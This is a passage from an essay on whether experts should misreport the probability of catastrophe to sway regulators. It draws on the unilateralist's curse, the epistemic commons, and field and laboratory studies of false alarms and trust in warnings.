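Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had already set out the mathematics in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). Suppose *N* people are each considering a step of unknown true value *V*. Each person's estimate equals *V* plus an independent random error, and each takes the step if their estimate is above zero.

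Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is negative, a person rightly holds back as long as their error is no larger than −*V*, which has a chance of *F*(−*V*). All *N* people hold back with a chance of *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of going ahead. With five people, the chance that at least one does is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. If *V* were +1, five people would fail to take the step only if all of them misjudged it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

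The problem in this model arises because the highest estimate determines the outcome, even though nobody is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the highest estimate gets further from the truth, while the average of many independent estimates gets more accurate.

In the running example, the lie saves 20,000 lives before its side effects. Misleading the agency that builds shelters loses 15,000, and a 25% risk of wasting one later warning loses 16,250. With both included, the lie loses 11,250 lives. An advocate who overlooked the shelters would think it saved 3,750, and one who overlooked the later warning would think it saved 5,000. Round the true loss to 10,000 lives, and suppose the advocates' estimates have a standard deviation of 10,000:

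| Number of advocates | Chance that at least one tells the lie | Lives the most optimistic advocate expects it to save, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −10,000 |
| 2 | 29% | −4,400 |
| 5 | 58% | 1,600 |
| 10 | 82% | 5,400 |
| 20 | 97% | 8,700 |

### Allowing for the curse

Auction bidders face a similar problem, which economists call the *winner's curse*. If bidders can only estimate what an item is worth, the winner is usually someone who has overestimated it, and so pays too much. A sensible bidder therefore considers what the item is probably worth if everyone else has valued it lower, and bids less than their original estimate.

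An advocate can reason the same way. Their decision matters only if nobody else tells the lie, so they should ask how good the lie is likely to be if everyone else has judged it not worth telling. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an action's value should be before they act on it, assuming that the true values of such actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in the estimates do. The threshold is zero for one person, 0.54 standard deviations for two, and about 1 for four.

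Each of the four advocates in the running example should therefore lie only if they expect the lie to save at least 10,000 lives. If the lie would in fact lose 10,000 lives, this threshold cuts the chance that someone tells it from 50% to 9%. If it would in fact save 10,000, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses game theory to model how fully rational people would act. Suppose 15 scientists could each publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each has an impression of which it is that is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression might reason that if nobody else is publishing, the others must have unfavourable ones, and so stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever their impression, so silence reveals nothing about what the others think. The only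 equilibrium leaves the decision partly to chance, with each scientist who has a favourable impression publishing about one time in seven.

| How the 15 scientists decide | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of not publishing a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for what the others would do | 43% | 18% |
| One named scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% |
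| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Scientists who decide rationally but separately avoid near-certain disaster, though on average they do slightly worse than if one scientist, chosen in advance, decided for them all. Voting works far better because it uses every scientist's impression.

People probably fall short of even this standard. Eyster and Rabin (2005) argue that people underestimate how much others' actions reflect what they know, and use this to explain the winner's curse. An advocate who made the same mistake would see nineteen colleagues report 10% and not ask whether they had good reasons for not changing the number.

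Experiments suggest the same. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In one of the games, which Baldava describes in *Unilateralist*, a reward is in box A or box B, and each player gets a private clue of known reliability. If any player chooses B, the whole group has to open it.

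Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better, although others might have known more. Sometimes they held back because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. Overall they acted too often, but less so when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The dislike of sole responsibility may be a weak restraint on someone who misreports a probability, because they expect nobody to find out that they are responsible.

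### Where the model fits loosely

In the model, one person is enough. Whether one false number is enough depends on how the regulator combines the numbers it hears. Suppose five experts each have a credence of 10%, and the regulator acts at 20%:

| What the regulator goes by | What it takes to trigger the measure |
|---|---|
| The highest number | One expert says 20% |
| The average | One expert says 60%, or all five say 20% |
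| The median | Three experts say 20% |
| The lowest number | All five experts say 20% |

The curse applies directly only in the first row, which may describe a regulator who learns about risks from headlines. It works in reverse in the last row, where the regulator acts only when every adviser reports a high risk. One official who says 2% to prevent panic can then block a warning that the others rightly support. Bostrom and colleagues count such cases as part of the curse and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

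When the regulator uses an average, false numbers add up or cancel out. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) model a decision-maker who averages reports, and find a "tug-of-war" in which some people exaggerate and others exaggerate in the opposite direction in response. If one of the five experts says 60%, an opponent of the measure can say 0% and bring the average down to 18%. The regulator then does nothing, as it would have if everyone had been honest, but two of its five numbers are false. If all five experts secretly want the measure and each says 60%, expecting the others to be honest, the average is 60%. An agency that sets its budget in proportion to the risk would then spend six times as much as the honest estimates would justify.

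Adding people makes the outcome worse when the highest estimate decides, but can improve it when the estimates are pooled. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) considers a city that asks advisers about flooding before it builds barriers. An adviser with ties to a construction company wants to overstate the risk, while one whose property would lose value wants to understate it. No system of payments and decision rules can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew their real beliefs, but the effect of the manipulation shrinks as the number of advisers grows.

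Having many advocates may also make honesty harder to sustain. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, model a policymaker who polls people with differing information and ideologies. Everyone may answer truthfully in a small poll, but in a large one extremists do not, though centrists still can. The estimates of people with the strongest views on a hazard may therefore need the most checking.

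The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but advocates who read the same papers and talk to one another will share many of their mistakes. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of twenty advocates tells the lie falls from 97% to about 65%. But shared mistakes are harder to correct. If everyone has forgotten the shelters, neither a vote nor a higher threshold will reveal the omission.

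Finally, one false number may do very little damage. Suppose a lie would lose only 1,000 lives, and the estimates are as uncertain as before. Each advocate then has a 46% chance of thinking the lie beneficial, so about nine of the twenty would lie. The damage from these lies adds up, and the chance that at least one advocate lies doesn't measure the total.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, someone who is acting for the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to comply.

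People can share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. They can privately adjust their estimates to allow for the curse, as the four advocates did above. Or they can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. Deferring to laws and institutions, or holding a vote, is more sensible. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to this until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

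Most of these methods are hard to use for a secret lie, because anyone the advocate consults could expose it. The advocate can still raise their threshold for lying without consulting anyone, but they need some idea of how many others could tell the lie and how widely those people's estimates vary. The paper also suggests imagining a vote among everyone able to act, and acting only if most would approve. An advocate who imagined this vote honestly would often conclude that colleagues would object.

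But the colleagues might approve of misreporting. If everyone on a panel believed 10%, but most wanted to say 20%, or to say 2% to keep the public calm, a member who revealed the shared estimate would be the one acting unilaterally. Bostrom and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2013, that conformity helps powerful groups hold together. In their example, society is better off if each boss of a criminal cartel is quick to leave.

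They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. To avoid this, they suggest including people outside the group in the vote. If the vote were on whether to report a false probability, this would probably mean including the regulator and the public, who would seldom vote to be deceived.

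### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and his co-authors admit that their principle does badly when they test it on history, because many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. In the working paper, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this "embarrassing for our argumentation". They dropped Galileo from the published version but kept the general doubt.

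Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations for why unilateral action seems to have worked well in the past. Its successes may be more memorable than its failures. Humanity may have been lucky, since betting repeatedly on science and innovation is in effect one large bet that happened to pay off. Or people may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. But if people are still too deferential, adopting it could make things worse, which they compare to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

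Hornbein (2020) takes the last possibility further in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. He argues that people who act alone already face social pressure, loss of funding and sometimes prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles. He thinks people who want to stop something should point to specific harms. His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree. If so, adding a deliberate principle would make them conform too much.

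The experiments by Lewis and colleagues count against this last suggestion, at least for choices made in private with no social pressure. Hornbein's history is better evidence about people under such pressure, but it gives little support to misreporting. Galileo, Semmelweis and Ellsberg defied their peers by making public what they believed to be true. Schindler did deceive Nazi officials, but they were bent on murder, and he was not trying to help them make a better decision.

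Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for further testing, because later stages are designed to catch them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from letting them try. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three.

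By this reasoning, the speaker's own restraint matters most for forecasts that nobody can score, such as those of extinction.

### The honest outlier

Conformity can also stop someone from telling the truth. "Comply in action, defy in thought" makes sense for spraying sulphates, because a country can think the plan good and still refrain. It makes less sense for stating a probability, an action whose purpose is to tell others what the speaker thinks. An expert who privately believes 45% but says 20% to fit in with colleagues complies in action by misreporting.

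Suppose four experts each have a credence of 15% and a fifth, who has seen evidence the others have not, has a credence of 45%. The average is 21%, so a regulator who uses the average adopts the measure. If 21% is the best estimate, adopting it saves a net 53,000 lives. If the fifth expert says 20% instead, the average is 16% and the regulator does nothing.

The fifth expert might sincerely revise their credence after learning that four colleagues disagree. Stating the revised number is honest, but it can still lose information. If all five experts move halfway towards the average, the four rise to 18%, the fifth falls to 33%, and the average stays at 21%. If only the fifth moves, the average falls to 18.6% and the regulator does nothing. In practice, groups put more pressure on the outlier than on the majority, and some people who work on AI policy report feeling it. An expert can avoid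 the loss by reporting both the credence they reached alone and the one they hold after hearing the others.

A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws a similar distinction between talk and action: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The reader argues that agreement among forecasters is stronger evidence when they have thought independently, so people should form their own views and then draw on many views to make important decisions.

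### A plain rule of honesty

A simpler rule would be to state your credence or say nothing. It stops a lone advocate from exaggerating, without anyone having to count the other advocates or imagine a vote. It also lets the outlier whose credence is 45% say so, and it forbids a lie agreed on by a whole panel, which conformity might require.

The rule has to be firm. Suppose it allowed an exception for anyone who expected a lie to save at least 10,000 lives. If the lie would in fact lose 10,000 lives, each advocate might have about a 2% chance of misjudging it badly enough to use the exception. The chance that at least one advocate does so is 37% among twenty advocates and 90% among a hundred. When an exception depends on each person's own estimate, the people who use it will mostly be those whose estimates are wrong. This strengthens the rule-consequentialist case for a simple rule.

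Some form of the curse remains even when every expert is honest. If twenty honest experts have credences centred on 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest will on average be about 19%. A regulator who listens only to the most alarming expert will still overestimate the risk, so regulators need to combine the experts' estimates sensibly.

Publishing a true number can also be harmful, as when an honest estimate of 10% starts a race to build the technology. The rule permits silence but does not settle when to choose it, and conformity is more useful here. Experts could decide together whether to publish while still requiring any published number to be sincere. The drawback is that a majority could suppress a warning, as it might have done with Ellsberg's documents.

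The curse alone does not prove that advocates should never lie. Suppose the true values of possible lies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 lives, the same as the errors. Some lies are then beneficial, and the worst ones look harmful to every advocate, so nobody tells them. If a single advocate lies whenever it seems worthwhile, this saves about 2,800 lives per hazard on average compared with never lying. With twenty advocates, the gain shrinks to about 900.

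The result changes if lies tend to be harmful, as they would be if people often overlook damage to trust. With a single advocate, a ban does better only if the average possible lie would lose nearly 9,000 lives, but with twenty advocates the threshold falls to a little over 1,000. The more people who could tell the lie, the less harmful lies need to be on average for a ban to be best.

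## The cost to everyone else who relies on the number: the epistemic commons

The case for banning a lie is stronger when more advocates could tell it and when more people might hear it. If an expert believes the probability of catastrophe is 10% but reports 20%, and a regulator cites the 20%, then charities, insurers and other scientists can use that figure for decisions the expert knows nothing about. It can mislead them even if nobody discovers what the expert believed.

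These people share the *epistemic commons*, the public information and trust that many people rely on and no one owns. Joshi (2021), in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, compares it to the atmosphere, which people can pollute, and the ocean, which they can overfish. He starts from how little anyone knows on their own. Most people think they understand how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it, and they get by because the answer is easy to look up. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance of an eruption either, so people look that up too. Joshi worries mainly that social pressure keeps people quiet, but misreporting a probability damages the same commons.

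### A foundation choosing between two dangers

Suppose a charitable foundation can fund one of two safety programmes that cost the same. The first tackles the disaster in the running example, and the second tackles a different disaster, which would also kill a million people and has a probability of 15%. Each programme removes 30% of the original risk. The first works on different causes from the regulator's measure, so it prevents 30,000 deaths on average whether or not the regulator acts. The second prevents 45,000.

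A foundation that hears 10% makes the right choice. If it hears 20%, it expects the programme against the expert's disaster to prevent 60,000 deaths and funds that programme instead. This mistake loses 15,000 lives on average, which reduces the misreport's gain from 20,000 lives to 5,000. If a second foundation makes the same mistake, the misreport loses 10,000 lives overall.

GiveWell, which chooses grants by their estimated cost-effectiveness, faces choices like this. Its *Guidance on Burden* compares two estimates of maternal mortality in Nigeria. A United Nations group puts it at 1,047 deaths per 100,000 live births, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation puts it at 299. GiveWell says that such differences could substantially change which grants it makes. Nothing suggests that either group misreported, but their estimates can affect grants that neither had in mind. GiveWell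 now plans to consult several sources, which would protect it from one false number but not from many that err in the same direction.

The expert could object that 15% is a convenient choice for the other disaster. Suppose its probability could be anything from 0% to 40%, with every value equally likely. The false number then misleads the foundation only if the probability is between 10% and 20%, a one in four chance, and the average loss in that range is 15,000 lives. Each foundation that uses the number therefore loses 3,750 lives on average. It would take six such foundations to cancel the 20,000, and an expert whose number becomes public cannot know how many will use it.

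Some unforeseen listeners, such as another regulator that ignores foreign deaths, might also make a better decision after hearing 20%. But by the expert's own estimate, a listener who counts every death and trusts the expert cannot gain, because the true number already leads that listener to the best choice.

Joshi advises against noble lies because nobody can foresee their wider, long-term effects. Hannon replies in *Is There a Duty to Speak Your Mind?* that people sometimes have good reason to think speaking their mind will do more harm than good. An act consequentialist could add that unknown effects may be good as well as bad. But the foundation's mistake is a reason to expect bad effects, at least among listeners who trust the number and have no existing error for it to correct.

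Exposure would limit this kind of harm. If someone revealed the expert's real estimate after a year, the foundation could move its money. Keeping that estimate secret protects the expert's credibility but leaves everyone else relying on the false number for longer.

### Distrust of honest colleagues

When people learn that some experts misreport, they often cannot tell which ones. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) uses the term *epistemic pollution* for misleading material that makes reliable sources harder to recognise. In one of his examples, pharmaceutical companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Levy argues that when this became known, it made academic journals in general look less legitimate. He considers this loss of trust rational, because someone who knows that scientists sometimes use questionable methods should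 be slower to accept any scientist's findings. He argues from cases and does not measure how far trust fell.

Advocates for a cause share a reputation in the same way. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an early scandal at GiveWell, whose two founders had promoted it on blogs and email forums without revealing their connection to it. GiveWell's reputation suffered when people found out. The essay argues that the episode could also have significantly harmed effective altruism, the wider movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. GiveWell limited the damage by apologising publicly and writing to all its donors. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt similarly argue that inconsiderate behaviour can harm a whole community's reputation as well as trust among its members.

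The expert who says 20% is therefore risking credibility shared with other experts. The regulator may discount the next warning from a colleague who has never misreported anything and had no say in the expert's decision.

### Losing track of what experts believe

Honest reports let experts learn from one another, and let everyone else see what the experts think. Joshi shows how silence can prevent this. Three engineers all know that a dam has good materials and a sound structure. One also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. No single problem is reason enough to expect a failure, but the three together are. Because each engineer keeps quiet to avoid seeming negative, all three reasonably believe that the dam will hold, and it breaks.

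A false number can also mislead other experts. Suppose four colleagues share the expert's true credence of 10%. They respect the expert, so when they hear 20% they each move a quarter of the way towards it, to 12.5%. A survey of all five now gives an average of 14%, although four of them answered sincerely. The expert might then take the colleagues' higher figures as independent support. If the expert later confesses, the colleagues may not remember how much of their own estimate came from the lie.

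Understating the probability can hide existing agreement. If ten experts all believe 10% but say 2% to avoid sounding alarmist, each may conclude that the other nine are unworried. Social scientists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, and some people who warn about AI accuse their colleagues of causing it. Joshi thinks a single dissenter can often end it. But that works only if people believe the dissenter, and in a field known for exaggeration, they may assume that an expert who says 10% really believes 2%.

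Misreporting also makes the expert's own errors harder to correct. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* points out that if someone lies for a cause and their private reasoning is wrong, the damage grows with the number of people they deceived. Suppose an expert privately estimates 10% when the right figure is 2%. If the expert publishes the reasoning behind the 10%, a critic can find the mistake. If the expert reports 20% instead, they have to offer some other justification, and critics will spend their time on an argument the expert never relied on.

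### Why each advocate sees a gain

Levy calls epistemic pollution a collective action problem. Most people would be better off with much less of it, but no individual can reduce it significantly, and anyone who holds back alone does worse than those who do not. In the running example, the misreport looks better and better to an advocate who follows only one disaster:

| Foundations misled | Net lives saved from the expert's disaster | Lives lost to other disasters | Overall effect |
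|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | +20,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 45,000 | +5,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 90,000 | −10,000 |

An impartial consequentialist would use the last column. But the people who specialise in a disaster know its victims and its budget best, and they may never hear that a programme against some other disaster lost its funding.

The misreport also gives honest colleagues a reason to copy it. An expert on the 15% disaster who sees the foundation respond to an inflated 20% could restore the right choice by saying 30%, and she might do so purely to save the extra 15,000 lives. Both numbers would then be false, and whichever expert went back to reporting honestly first would lose influence to the other. Levy describes a similar problem in scientific publicity. Researchers would probably prefer that nobody exaggerated their findings, but universities and funders reward media attention,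 so each researcher feels pressure to exaggerate too.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced this problem with estimates of disease. Until the early 1990s, separate WHO programmes each estimated the toll of the diseases they worked on, and Tichenor and Sridhar (2020) report in *Metric partnerships* that these estimates were heavily skewed towards overestimation. The first Global Burden of Disease study, published in 1993, was intended partly to separate measurement from advocacy.

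In *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, Mathers (2020) recalls that when he was responsible for clearing WHO's statistics, from 2003 to 2017, technical departments sometimes interpreted data in ways that gave higher numbers, to attract action and funding, or lower ones, to emphasise achievement. They had to revise the figures before WHO released them. Mathers does not say how often this happened or whether the staff disbelieved their own figures, so these may not have been misreports in the strict sense. But his account shows that the incentive to skew estimates can work in either direction, and that an office responsible for every disease can restrain it.

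Such an office can check its figures for separate causes of death against the total number of deaths. If enough of the figures are inflated, their sum will exceed the total. Forecasters of catastrophe have no comparable total against which to check the probabilities of a pandemic, a nuclear war and an eruption.

### One voice among thousands

An act consequentialist can accept all of this and reply that the argument for misreporting already required the speaker to count side effects. On this view, if the lie misleads one foundation but still saves 5,000 lives, it is right. And if thousands of people are already making claims about risk, one more false number may change almost nothing. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* describes the same reasoning in someone who is tempted to throw rubbish into a shared water supply because they think a little pollution won't matter.

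A speaker who misreports the probability can't easily claim that the lie has little effect on others. The lie does good only if the regulator acts on it, and a speaker influential enough to change a government's decision may well be influential enough to mislead a foundation. The claim is more plausible for a private briefing that nobody else will see, but a regulator usually has to give public reasons for imposing a costly measure, which may reveal the number.

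Hannon suggests that distortions might also do little damage when they offset each other. If one community suppresses the evidence on one side of a question and another suppresses the evidence on the other side, the overall picture may still be balanced. Opposite lies about a probability can likewise cancel out in an average, but only for listeners who hear both, and only if the lies happen to be equally large.

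Shared trust can also collapse suddenly, so even one more false report can be risky. Some experts may report a 25% probability of catastrophe when they believe it is 10%. A regulator who knows how many of the 25% reports are false still acts on them as long as no more than a third are. If sixty are honest and thirty are false, the regulator acts on all ninety, but with one more false report it acts on none of them, including the sixty honest ones.

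The thirty-first liar hopes to save 20,000 lives but causes the regulator to abandon thirty measures worth 20,000 lives each and sixty worth 65,000 each, a loss of 4.5 million lives. An expert who thinks any number of other liars from 0 to 99 is equally likely has a 30% chance of saving 20,000 lives by lying and a 1% chance of losing 4.5 million, so the lie loses 39,000 lives on average. A regulator with only a rough idea of the number of false reports might withdraw trust more gradually, and each lie would then do some of the damage.

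This reply fails if the expert knows that only three others are lying, because one more false report will not change how the regulator treats the other reports. It also fails if the expert knows that fifty are lying, because the regulator has already stopped listening. An act consequentialist would then have little trust left to protect, although a false report could still mislead a foundation that does not know about the lying.

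### Whether the argument needs a rule

Joshi calls people who never help to maintain the epistemic commons free riders, like the roommate who never washes the dishes. The description fits someone who misreports, since people believe a false estimate of 20% only because other experts usually report what they believe. But an act consequentialist who cares only about well-being will not count unfairness itself as a loss, and so will see a free ride that harms nobody as a benefit.

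Hannon asks why some contributions to the commons should be duties when others, such as editing Wikipedia, surely are not. He suggests the answer may depend on how much damage would follow if nobody contributed, or on whether people could want everyone to behave that way. Both tests, like rule consequentialism, consider what happens when people in general do something. So if there is a duty to protect the commons even when one lie would do no damage, it must rest on a rule or a principle of fairness.

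Neither is needed to account for the harm to the foundation's decision. Fifteen thousand lost lives count under any form of consequentialism, and an expert who ignores them has miscalculated. A rule becomes useful when the expert believes no such foundation exists. That belief is usually a guess, and advocates for a single cause have reason to make it too easily.

Levy thinks reducing epistemic pollution will almost certainly take some coercion, by governments or by institutions that can penalise people who do not cooperate. He would not exempt genuinely earth-shattering findings from rules against hype, because they are rare and their importance should be evident without exaggeration. Someone warning of a catastrophe could answer that a regulator who ignores an honest 10% has missed its importance. But an exception for such findings would have the same weakness as Hooker's exception for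 disasters, since too many people would think they qualified. An act consequentialist can support penalties on these grounds even while believing that a few of the lies deterred would have saved lives.

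## Experiments and field studies on false alarms and trust

How much trust an expert loses by reporting a false number is partly an empirical question. The earlier calculations assumed that a regulator who discovers a lie stops listening to the expert. Most of the available research measures how people respond to warnings after false alarms, which is slightly different from how they respond to discovering a lie.

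An honest warning can turn out to be a false alarm. If an expert truthfully reports a 25% chance of disaster for each of a hundred hazards, about 75 will pass without one. Similarly, about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. A false alarm is different from a misreport, which misstates the speaker's belief whether or not the disaster happens.

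The public does not always distinguish honest false alarms from deliberate ones. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 Americans what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them said that forecasters had lied. The National Weather Service has no system for telling people afterwards that a warning was false, or why, so they have to guess whether it was an honest mistake.

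### Over-cautious advice in the laboratory

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effects of false alarms with a game about salting roads. LeClerc (2014) describes the game in more detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The players were psychology students, and the analysis covers 354 of them. On each of 60 simulated nights, a player saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. Leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

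Most players also had a computer aid that advised them whether to salt. For different groups, LeClerc set the aid to recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing. A lower setting produced more false alarms, and a higher one missed more of the 18 freezing nights:

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Share of its warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 6 | How much more often players chose what it advised than players without an aid did |
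|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 16% |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 17% |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 0% |

The first row closely resembles the running example, in which the regulator acts at 20% and the expert wants action at 10%. Compared with the 20% setting, the 10% setting lowered trust by 0.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and players followed the advice less. The 10% advice covered every freezing night, but players who received it without probabilities made choices with an expected loss of $1,084 a night, the same as players who had no aid.

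The last row is relevant to understating a probability. Players who received the fewest false alarms reported the most trust, but the advice influenced their choices no more than having no advice did. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes may have offset the benefit of fewer false alarms. An official who understates the probability as 2% to keep people calm risks a similar failure if the disaster happens.

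Some players also saw the actual probability of freezing. At the 20% setting, this reduced their expected loss from $1,050 to $991 a night and made them follow the advice more. Raising the setting to 30% had no significant effect on losses or compliance. Telling people the probability therefore helped more than adjusting how readily the aid warned them. But the players bore the losses from their own mistakes, whereas the regulator in the running example ignores most of the deaths and would not act on an honestly reported probability of 10%.

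An earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation suggests that trust returns slowly. Players who saw a run of forecasts with large errors before a run of more accurate ones did not regain their trust during the game. These forecasts were inaccurate rather than dishonest, and the players were students with a few dollars at stake. Random assignment makes it likely that the settings caused the differences in the table. But false alarms varied only from 53% to 68% of warnings, so those differences cannot show what happens when warnings are nearly always right.

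### What people do when a tornado warning arrives

Field studies involve real stakes, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to places with many false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as storm strength and how far in advance warnings were issued. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Trainor and colleagues attribute a larger range, 29% to 40%, to an earlier analysis by the same economists.

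This evidence concerns casualties, the outcome that matters most, but casualty records do not show whether the victims ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that were measured.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010 to ask what people had done. They compared the answers with each county's record of false alarms over the previous three years. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower. For example, if 70% of people would have acted in one county, about 66% would have acted in the other. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower.

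People showed this pattern without seeming to know how often warnings in their area had been false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms there at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. Neither these ratings nor trust in local forecasters predicted whether people acted. They may have learned from experience to respond less without keeping count. But the study had only 17 county records to compare, and the events in those counties ranged from false alarms to tornadoes near the top of the damage scale. Other differences between the counties could also explain the result. Only 11% of the households called gave an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

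Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find the same pattern in *Cry Wolf Effect*. They combined four online surveys of about 4,160 people in twelve southeastern states with five years of county records. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the county average was about 87%. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether respondents said they had acted on a warning. Those who perceived a higher share were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by 0.8% per percentage point.

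That last result is odd, because people who thought warnings were more accurate also acted more. Perhaps those who follow the weather closely notice both the hits and the misses. The finding that the actual share of false warnings had no effect is also weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, and few lived anywhere with a good record, so the share varied little among participants.

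Other research is just as divided. According to Trainor and colleagues, most of the older work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found that false alarms did little harm. LeClerc cites field data suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. But Lim and colleagues describe a study by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) in which false alarms and missed tornadoes each reduced people's intentions to respond and their trust in the National Weather Service. False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence does not support a general rule that people stop listening after a few of them.

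One reason may be that people rarely resent a false alarm. On a five-point scale, participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys reported 1.6 points more relief after a false alarm than during a warning, and no significant change in anger. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess the next one. People who learned that the forecaster had lied might still be relieved, but they would have a new reason to be angry.

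### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

Research on vaccine messages offers a closer test of the choice between telling people something discouraging and leaving it out. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports a total sample of more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to pick favourable results afterwards.

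Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. An act consequentialist can point out that if honesty leads fewer people to take a good vaccine, some of them may die. But the failure of vague reassurance to increase acceptance also counts against assuming that a soothing message will achieve its purpose.

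The experiments measured attitudes soon after people read a message. They do not show whether the extra trust would persuade more people to accept a later vaccine, which it would have to do for openness to save lives overall. The vague messages also contained no false probability for readers to discover later, so the experiments are better evidence about withholding a risk than about lying about it.

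Openness does not always involve this trade-off. The Communication Initiative describes a British trial in April 2021 that randomly assigned 2,928 adults to different messages about COVID-19 vaccines. One message used the National Health Service's persuasive style, while a balanced one set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and that it seemed slightly more trustworthy to those with neutral or negative views of the vaccines, the people a persuasive message most needs to reach.

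In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists' and politicians' statements about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, 61% felt that key information was missing, and 91% blamed communication they could not understand. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the statements caused the scepticism, and people who dislike a vaccine may look for someone to blame. It does suggest that distrust can spread from one vaccine to others.

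Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, find that the effect of admitting uncertainty on trust depends on whether the evidence fits the reader's prior belief. An honest estimate of a 5% to 20% chance of disaster might therefore affect trust differently among people who already fear the disaster and people who dismiss it.

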